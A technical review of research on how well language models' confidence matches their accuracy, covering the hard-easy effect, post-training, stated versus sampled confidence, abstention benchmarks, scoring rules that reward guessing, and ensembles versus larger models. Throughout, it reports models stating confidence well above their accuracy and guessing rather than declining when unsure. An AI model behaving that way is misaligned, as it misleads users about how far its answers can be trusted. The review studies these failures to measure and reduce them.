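If a model's confidence varies less than its accuracy from test to test, it will be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in eleven language models. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits the freedom to choose favourable results afterwards.

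Across all the tests, the models' confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, where they answered 58.6% correctly, and when judging whether given answers were false. All but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on school science questions and reading comprehension. The figure for the logic problems is less reliable than the others because the researchers removed every question for which any model failed to give a usable response, leaving only 86 of 230.

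These tests differ in subject as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability for each guess. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the confidence was 80.5% and the true probability 92.0%.

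LifeEval is also useful because it largely removes the effect of accuracy. Nobody can predict an individual's death precisely, so even the best possible guesses would average only 56.8%, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 54.5%. Their calibration still varied widely. The last column of the table shows how much overconfidence grows with difficulty. It is near 0 if confidence follows difficulty closely, and near 1 if confidence hardly changes.

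| Model | Average true probability | Average confidence | ECE | Hard-easy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
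| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |

Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changes with difficulty. The two Llama models are the only pair in the table that differ mainly in size, and the larger one had the higher ECE. It was five points more accurate but twelve points more confident.

The five models that their developers market as reasoning models, including the last three in the table, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. The correlation between their confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others. Accuracy can't explain a difference this large, so some released models really are better calibrated than others. But the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning or scale caused the difference, because the two groups also differ in age, size and post-training. The life tables may also have been in some models'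 training data, and a model that had memorized them could give accurate probabilities without being well calibrated on other questions.

Michael and colleagues suggest a statistical explanation for the hard-easy effect. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does. People and models could therefore show the same pattern without sharing a psychological bias.

Because of the hard-easy effect, the apparent benefit of scale depends on the test. The same questions are easier for a larger model, so its overconfidence shrinks on a hard test and its underconfidence can grow on an easy one. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a comparison of twelve models, the gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger on hard tasks for every model. For an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the gap rose from 41 points on standard tasks to 63 on hard ones,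 and for the 30-billion-parameter version it rose from 17 to 57. The larger model's advantage was therefore 24 points on the standard tasks but only 6 on the hard ones.

### A proposed scaling law for uncertainty

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, suggest an "empirical scaling law" for the uncertainty of language models. They tested 21 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia questions, school mathematics and short programs. Larger models had lower uncertainty estimates. Among the models whose internal values the researchers could read, this held for all the methods.

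Larger models are usually more accurate, so they should be less uncertain if they are well calibrated. But growing overconfidence would also lower uncertainty. Suppose a small model is right half the time with an average confidence of 50%, and a larger one is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 90%. Uncertainty has fallen from 50% to 10% and accuracy has risen, but calibration has worsened because the larger model's average confidence is 20 points too high. A scaling law for calibration would have to show that the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks as models grow.

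For many of the 21 methods, that gap is undefined without a further step. Some measure how much a model's sampled answers differ from one another, and this score must be fitted to labelled answers before it gives a probability of being right. A larger model's answers may vary less because it is consistently right or because it repeats the same mistake. The relation between model size and variety also depends on the task, since Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models wrote a greater variety of correct programs.

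Ou and colleagues also tested how well the methods rank answers and how well calibrated they are. These tests are more direct evidence of whether scale helps than the size of the estimates is. Five models from three families are too few to establish a law, though they can suggest a trend.

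## Calibration in assistants after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence that larger language models are better calibrated comes from base models, but most people use assistants that have gone through post-training. In theory, reinforcement learning damages calibration, and the chat models in Ren and colleagues' survey had higher calibration error than the base models. Whether users benefit from a base model's calibration depends on how much of it survives post-training and whether it shows in what the assistant writes.

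### The first comparisons, in 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick experiment on models they had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. Since the same temperature worked for all three, RLHF seems to have sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount on each. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

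A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included two calibration plots for part of MMLU, based on the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters A to D. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often each answer was right, but the match was much worse after post-training. Neither plot shows results with an adjusted temperature, so we can't tell how much of the miscalibration was the uniform kind that Kadavath and colleagues had corrected with that adjustment.

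Post-training made GPT-4 better at rejecting common misconceptions but made its probabilities less reliable on exam questions. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF produced a large improvement.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* covers a single model, so it does not compare sizes. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. But if both models gave most of their answers very high probabilities, these figures would mainly reflect each model's accuracy.

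### Why reward concentrates probability

If the only goal is a high reward for correct answers, the best policy is to always give the answer most likely to be right. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which softens this effect. Let $p_k$ be the starting model's probability for answer $k$, $r_k$ the average reward for that answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The distribution with the best balance of reward and penalty is

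$$\pi_k \;\propto\; p_k\, e^{r_k/\beta}.$$

Suppose that more probable answers also earn more reward, so that $r_k = c\ln p_k$ for some positive $c$. Then

$$\pi_k \;\propto\; p_k^{\,1+c/\beta},$$

which is the starting distribution at a lower temperature. If $1+c/\beta$ is 2.5, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 84%, 15% and 1%. Dividing the logits by 2.5 restores the original values exactly. This may be roughly what happened to the models that Kadavath and colleagues repaired.

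Real rewards need not follow this pattern. If raters prefer an answer for its tone or because it agrees with them, training can push an answer that deserves 30% probability above one that deserves 60%, and no temperature will reverse the order. A single temperature also fails if training sharpens the probabilities more on some questions than on others. For example, if training moves the answer to one two-option question from a deserved 60% to 99%, and the answer to another from a deserved 90% to 99%, any temperature will give both answers the same confidence.

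Extreme probabilities can still contain useful information. With two options, confidences of 99.9% and 99% look almost the same, but temperature scaling at T = 5 turns them into 80% and 71%. A model may therefore look severely overconfident and still rank its answers well.

A larger comparison suggests that this kind of sharpening is common. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GPT-4 analysis on open models from five developers, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used four multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Instruction tuning raised ECE in most model families, though not in Mistral's. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question.

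The reasoning models gpt-oss, from OpenAI, and Magistral, from Mistral, settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities became concentrated on it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options, and their calibration was about as good as that of base models or better. These differences correlated with the developer rather than the model's size or architecture. Müller and colleagues hypothesize that the training process is responsible, but they had no access to its details.

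Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B also suggests that the training process affects calibration. None of these studies applies identical post-training to several sizes of one model, an experiment that would show whether scale helps preserve calibration.

### Confidence stated in words

Chat assistant users see one answer and perhaps a statement of how sure the assistant is, but not the probabilities behind it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, therefore asked OpenAI's models for a best guess and their confidence in it as a percentage. Their test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions with one stable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Two people had to arrive at the same answer independently, but about 3% of the reference answers are probably still wrong or disputable.

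Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but every model's confidence was much higher than its accuracy. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini. Wei and colleagues take this as support for the earlier finding that larger models are better calibrated.

Part of the difference must come from accuracy, since in a separate run GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini only 9%.

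The way Wei and colleagues chose the questions also makes models look more overconfident than they would be on ordinary questions. They kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions at 80% confidence and gets 80 right. Removing half of those 80 leaves 40 right answers out of 60, so its accuracy falls to 67% while its confidence stays at 80%. This selection affects GPT-4 and closely related models most. It can't fully explain the overconfidence, because models from other developers are overconfident on similar tests.

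*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) tested models on questions in Chinese and found that calibration of stated confidence improved with each step up in size within the open Qwen2.5 family, from 3 billion parameters to 7, 32 and 72 billion. All the models tested were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 50% sure. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) also found, on questions about software development, that accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it.

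Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Here too, the error can fall just because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence, so a lower error is good evidence of better self-assessment only if average confidence has also changed or AUROC has risen.

### Confidence measured by repetition

Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. By this measure, o1-preview was roughly calibrated, although the confidence percentages it stated were too high. So a post-trained model can still have fairly informative answer probabilities, but a user who asks only once doesn't see them.

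The result may slightly overstate how well calibrated o1-preview is. Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching text, so two wordings of the same answer could count as separate answers. This would lower the measured confidence and hide some overconfidence.

Müller and colleagues found a similar contrast in long scientific answers. Instruction-tuned models mostly stated one of a few high confidence scores, and these scores were unrelated to whether the answer was right. Agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated, including in models that reasoned before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues had used a related measure and found large calibration errors in post-trained models, so the two studies seem to conflict.

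Differences in method may explain the conflict. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as right or wrong, instead of choosing among all of them. One of their main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if accuracy were always 30 points below confidence. How often a model repeats an answer is probably a better guide than the percentage it states, but the evidence that this frequency is well calibrated in assistants is mixed.

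### Knowing more and declining more

An assistant can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. SimpleQA grades each response as correct, wrong or not attempted, so a model's accuracy can be measured separately from how it responds when it can't answer correctly. The last column below, calculated from Wei and colleagues' results, gives wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly.

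| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, when not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | 19.3% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 69% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 84% |

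The largest model in each family answered the most questions correctly, but it was not better at declining the others. When Claude 3 Opus failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of declining, compared with about a fifth of the time for the smaller Claude 3 models. The developer mattered more than size. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku answered similarly few questions correctly, but GPT-4o mini almost never declined, while Claude 3 Haiku usually did.

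A higher figure in the last column does not necessarily mean worse calibration. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models answer only when their confidence is above 50%. Model A has 60% confidence on half of 100 questions and 10% on the rest, so it gets 30 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 50. Model B has 60% confidence on all 100, so it gets 60 right, gets 40 wrong and declines none. The figure is 29% for A and 100% for B. A larger model may have more partial knowledge, which would lead it to attempt more questions and get more wrong. But partial knowledge can't explain the result for GPT-4o mini, which attempted 99% of the questions and got only 9% of those right.

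Scores that combine knowledge and declining have problems of their own. SimpleQA's single-number score is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among the attempted ones. With $c$ right answers and $m$ attempts on $N$ questions, it equals

$$F = \frac{2c}{N+m}.$$

Attempting one more question raises this score, $F$, on average if the probability $p$ of answering correctly is greater than $F/2$. GPT-4o scores 38%, so it would gain on average by guessing whenever it was more than 19% sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their score can reward guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

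### Questions that have no good answer

Some questions should get no direct answer from anyone, such as those with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include such questions, and found that scaling models did little to help them abstain. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers.

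Recognising that a problem lacks necessary information is a different skill from recognising gaps in one's own knowledge. A model that knows more facts is more likely to answer a trivia question correctly, but those facts can't supply a number that a word problem left out. If training problems always have a solution, the model is also never rewarded for pointing out that a problem can't be solved.

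*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models' internal states distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but the models do not abstain from answering the unsolvable ones. If this holds generally, post-training has preserved this information but has not trained the models to use it when responding.

### AA-Omniscience, 2025 to 2026

The most current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty by testing them on models from many developers. The models answer without search or other tools, and they are told in the prompt that declining to answer is better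 than being wrong.

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers. The benchmark reports accuracy and two other scores:

$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the same measure as the last column of the SimpleQA table, except in how it treats partially correct answers. The table below combines figures from several dates. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the other two scores with these formulas.

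| Model and date | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | ≈22% | 26% | ≈−6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | ≈46% | ≈20% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | ≈37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | ≈24% | ≈73% | 43 |

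The 2025 figures are from Jackson and colleagues. The April 2026 indices and GPT-5.5's accuracy are from Artificial Analysis, and the two hallucination rates are from BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026). In Artificial Analysis's September figures, GPT-6 Astra is just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, with an index of 44. The benchmark has since been updated to version 1.1, so small differences between dates may not be meaningful. The calculated values for Fable 5.1 assume that the formulas stayed the same.

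The best index rose from 4.8 to 44 in less than a year, and much of the improvement came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus and gave fewer wrong answers overall. But when it did not have the right answer, it was more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 13, the best in late 2025, also came mainly from accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

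The April models show that a model can be better at one of the two abilities and worse at the other. GPT-5.5 answered a larger share of all questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.7, by about 11 percentage points. But of the questions each model attempted, Opus 4.7 got about 70% right and GPT-5.5 about 61%, excluding partially correct answers. Someone who can check doubtful answers elsewhere might prefer Opus 4.7, even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

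OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes GPT-5 as having significantly fewer hallucinations than earlier models, especially when it reasons. This is consistent with a hallucination rate of 81%, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to make things up, even if it still does so on most of them.

A low hallucination rate isn't conclusive either. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and an index of 0, and that index would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. The benchmark doesn't record what a model would have answered if forced to guess, so it can't show whether the model would have got the declined questions wrong. Adding a forced guess after each refusal would measure this directly.

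### Comparing products instead of sizes

Outside tests such as these measure finished products. Testers usually can't run the base model behind a commercial assistant, and few developers disclose its size. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters, might explain why it had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience. In the same post, Artificial Analysis attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, which it did not link to size.

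Scores also depend on the settings. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 with high reasoning effort and 43 with the highest. The entry for Claude Fable 5 lists Opus 4.8 as a "fallback", so its score may combine answers from two models. A difference between two entries could come from scale, post-training, reasoning effort or the instructions given to the model.

Open models remove some of these obstacles, because their sizes are public and researchers can often test the base version too. But a developer may still post-train each size differently. Among these tests, the Qwen2.5 results on Chinese SimpleQA come closest to isolating scale, though they may partly reflect the larger models' higher accuracy.

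### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why assistants guess, which begins with pretraining. If a model has never seen a person's birthday and every date is equally plausible, it may give each date a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are calibrated, but any date it writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

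For arbitrary facts of this kind, they prove that the rate of false answers has a lower bound:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \text{small terms}.$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and $\delta$ is a simple measure of miscalibration. The number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many never appear, just as ecologists estimate the number of unseen species from those seen once. If 20% of birthday facts occur once in the training data, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds for any training algorithm, so it still applies to a larger model trained on the same data as long as $\delta$ stays small.

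In this sense, $\delta$ compares the model's text with its training text, where people rarely write "I don't know". An assistant that declines to answer whenever it lacks a fact must differ from that text. An honest assistant must therefore lose some of the base model's calibration, and the loss measured in GPT-4 would be worth accepting if it had led to reliable refusals.

The second part of the argument explains why post-training often fails to produce them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including Humanity's Last Exam, whose main score is accuracy. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers who optimise for these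 scores will produce models that guess, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding separate hallucination tests will help while the main leaderboards stay the same.

They propose that test instructions state a confidence target $t$ and that each wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A target of 50% implies a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% a penalty of 9. (For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.)

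The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it is doubtful that the incentive dictates the behaviour, because developers respond to the same leaderboards in very different ways. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 competed on many of the same tests, but their hallucination rates were 36% and 86% respectively. Either Anthropic optimised less for accuracy scores or it trained its model to decline to answer despite them. Either way, a developer could reduce guessing before the leaderboards changed.

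The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model that answers "probably Michio Sugeno, but I'm only 20% sure" can get full credit on an accuracy test if the name is right, so the test gives it no reason to claim 90% instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025), a talk by one of the paper's authors, goes further and says that penalizing errors and "I don't know" equally destroys calibration. That is plausible for the probabilities a model assigns to different answers, because rewarding correctness does concentrate them. But the inflated percentages that models state on SimpleQA need another explanation, such as human raters' preference for confident answers.

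AA-Omniscience comes close to the proposed grading, since its index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. However, its prompt instructs models to answer only if they are confident and doesn't state the 50% threshold. A model that interprets "confident" as 90% will decline a question on which it is 70% sure, and lose an expected 0.4 points.

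## Dedicated uncertainty methods tested against larger models

A developer who wants better confidence estimates can add a dedicated uncertainty method or switch to a larger model. Papers on dedicated methods usually compare one model with and without the method, which shows whether the method helps but not whether a larger model would have helped as much.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The uncertainty method and the larger model should start from the same pretrained model or model family, because better pretraining could otherwise explain the difference. They should also match either in cost, to help a developer choose between them, or in accuracy, to test whether the method does more than improve accuracy, since higher accuracy alone can lower ECE and the Brier score.

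The comparison should also report calibration and discrimination separately and give both options the same labelled examples. In the 2019 experiments on small images, temperature scaling still reduced calibration error after pretraining, so a larger model without recalibration is a weak baseline for a method that uses labels. Finally, the comparison should cover several model sizes, because differences between methods can disappear as models grow. This happened to the gap between two OOD detectors on DINOv3 features.

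Research on ensembles comes closest to meeting these conditions.

### Ensembles and larger image classifiers

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. This usually improves accuracy and calibration, and many researchers consider it the best way to estimate uncertainty. But an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as one of them. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single larger network of similar accuracy would do as well.

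The usual argument for ensembles relies on diversity. Networks trained on the same images should agree about familiar inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones, and a single network has no such signal. To test this, Abe and colleagues scored the uncertainty of a prediction $f(x)$ as

$$U(f(x)) = 1 - \sum_k f^{(k)}(x)^2,$$

where $f^{(k)}(x)$ is the probability of class $k$. This is 0 when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble of $M$ networks with average prediction $\bar f$, the uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

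$$U(\bar f(x)) = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i U(f_i(x))}_{\text{average uncertainty of the members}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \text{Var}_i\bigl[f_i^{(k)}(x)\bigr]}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

Suppose one network gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 50% each. The ensemble averages these to 70% and 30%, so its uncertainty is 0.42. The two networks' own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The remaining 0.08 comes from the ensemble's diversity.

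Abe and colleagues measured diversity in ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five networks of the same design. The unfamiliar images included newly collected test photographs, photographs of the same classes from another source, and images altered by blur or fog. Diversity was higher on the unfamiliar images, as the usual argument predicts. But among images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, diversity was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

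When the ensemble members were equally uncertain, diversity was no higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so it is not a separate signal of unfamiliarity. Diversity rises on unfamiliar images because each network becomes less certain there, which a single network's probabilities already show.

Diversity also explains why ensembles predict better, because it equals the amount by which averaging the members' predictions improves the Brier score (here summed over classes). If the first class is correct in the example above, the members score 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26, while the ensemble scores 0.18. The difference is again 0.08.

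Abe and colleagues then tested whether an ensemble and a larger network improve on the same images. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider network. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the newly collected photographs. Their per-image improvements over a single ResNet had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new photographs. Some correlation is automatic because both improvements are measured against the same network's errors, but these correlations were about as high as those between two ensembles, or two single networks, of matched performance. An ensemble and a larger network therefore seem to help with much the same images.

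Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and found that ensembles were no more robust to unfamiliar images than single networks with similar error on familiar ones. A single network's error on familiar images predicts its error on unfamiliar ones fairly well, and ensembles followed the same relation. The results were similar for log loss and the Brier score. Ensembles also had no lower RMS calibration error on unfamiliar images than single networks that were equally well calibrated on familiar ones. The conclusion also held for ensembles that mixed architectures and for methods that use less compute by imitating an ensemble within one network.

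These experiments are good evidence that ensembles have no special advantage when the classes stay the same and the images change. They do not test how well ensembles detect new classes, because every unfamiliar dataset contained the classes the networks had learned. The main comparisons also matched ensembles and single networks on accuracy, not compute. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, and some larger networks are badly calibrated, so ensembling can still be more convenient.

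### Ensemble disagreement in larger language models

A recent study of language models is more optimistic about ensembles. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement remains between models as they grow. They worked with log loss on the next token. Part of this loss, $E$, is irreducible, because even a perfect model could not predict every word that a person will write. The rest of an average member's loss $\bar L$ splits into two parts:

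$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ensemble}})}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ensemble}} - E)}_{\text{remaining error}}.$$

The spread is the amount by which ensembling reduces the loss. When the ensemble averages the members' log probabilities, the spread depends only on how much their predictions differ. The remaining error includes mistakes that all the members share. For example, if every member has learned the same false date, they agree on it, and the spread doesn't indicate the mistake.

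The models had little miscalibration for an ensemble to correct. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to the outputs of 45 released checkpoints, log loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34%. The proper-loss theory predicts this small post-processing gap for models pretrained on large datasets. Any benefit from an ensemble would therefore come from showing where a model's knowledge is incomplete, which calibration alone doesn't reveal.

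The ensembles came from open model families. In Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, the members differed only in their random seeds, while the Qwen ensembles paired a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained their own small character-level models. For models with $N$ parameters, they fitted

$$\text{spread} \propto N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \text{remaining error} \propto N^{-\alpha}.$$

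The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents.

| Models | $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ | Spread left after a tenfold increase in size | Remaining error left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 69% | 58% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | 76% | 53% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 63% | 47% |
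| Character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 83% | 68% |

For Pythia, the paper gives two values of $\gamma$, 0.138 and 0.200, both below its $\alpha$ of 0.285. Disagreement therefore shrinks as models grow, but more slowly than the error it doesn't capture, so it accounts for a growing share of the reducible loss. If that share began at 20%, the Qwen exponents would raise it to 26% after a tenfold increase in model size.

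The size of this effect is uncertain because nobody can measure the irreducible loss directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the fits with a range of plausible values for this loss, and the share grew only slightly for some of those values.

They also tested whether disagreement can identify the particular passages where a smaller model's predictions are far from those of a larger reference model. Among the larger public models, disagreement identified these passages better than the model's own entropy or a trained linear probe. This suggests that disagreement stays useful at scale, although the test misses mistakes that the reference model also makes.

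### Equal budgets and cheaper ensembles

The practical question is whether several models are better than one large model at the same cost. Suppose the choice is between $S$ models with $N$ parameters each and one model with $SN$ parameters trained on the same data. These options cost about the same to train and run. Let $aN^{-\eta}$ be the part of a single model's loss that depends on size, and $cN^{-\gamma}$ the spread of a very large ensemble. An ensemble of $S$ members then improves on one member by about $(1-1/S)\,cN^{-\gamma}$, while the larger model improves on it by $(1-S^{-\eta})\,aN^{-\eta}$. The ensemble wins when

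$$N^{\eta-\gamma} > \frac{a\,(1-S^{-\eta})}{c\,(1-1/S)}.$$

In the fitted families $\eta$ is larger than $\gamma$, so the left side keeps growing with model size and ensembles should eventually become the better option. The formula is a poor guide to when this will happen, because $\eta-\gamma$ is around 0.1 in most of the families. Finding the size at which the options are equal therefore means raising the ratio on the right to about the tenth power, and a 20% error in that ratio would change the answer by a factor of six.

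Most of the measured ensembles still had a higher loss than a single model with the same budget, although the gap generally narrowed with size. On specialised text, such as chess games and chemical notation, disagreement was greater and some ensembles won. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues write that their implications go against those of Abe and colleagues. But the results are compatible for current models, since a larger single model usually does at least as well in both. The conflict is mostly over an extrapolation to larger models.

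A useful ensemble also requires several separate pretraining runs, which few developers of large models could justify for uncertainty estimates alone. A cheaper approach is to train one model part of the way, then continue from that point several times with the data in different orders. If the copies share $b$ out of $T$ units of training, the fraction of the spread that they lose is approximately

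$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread, and copies that share the first 90% of training lose about 82%. Low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding the members for disagreeing. This increased disagreement but made the individual models worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

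### Training on graded answers

Other methods train a single model to judge its own answers, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared this approach with prompting. They removed the answer options from MMLU questions, so models had to write their own answers, and used another language model to grade those answers.

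Kapoor and colleagues measured prompted confidence using either a stated percentage or a version of P(True). Across the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models, more accurate models did not have lower ECE, and their AUROC was only slightly higher. With the original multiple-choice format, however, the probability of the chosen option was a better signal in stronger models. The benefit of scale that Kadavath and colleagues found with lettered options may therefore not extend to how people use assistants.

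Kapoor and colleagues then trained low-rank adapters to predict whether an answer was correct. They used three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, their chat versions, and about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets. A thousand graded answers were enough to outperform the untrained methods, and a training run took one to three GPU-days. After training, even the weakest model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, gave much better estimates than the most accurate model did with prompting alone. A small network on the model's frozen features was enough for multiple-choice questions, but open-ended questions required adapting the language model itself.

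Here a small model with a dedicated method directly beat larger models without it, but the trained models had thousands of graded answers, including 2,000 for temperature scaling, and the prompted models had none. Recalibrating the larger models with the same labels might have removed much of the difference in ECE, but temperature scaling would not have removed the difference in AUROC.

In one test, Kapoor and colleagues improved calibration substantially with little change in ranking. They added a training penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. Averaged over six models, this reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

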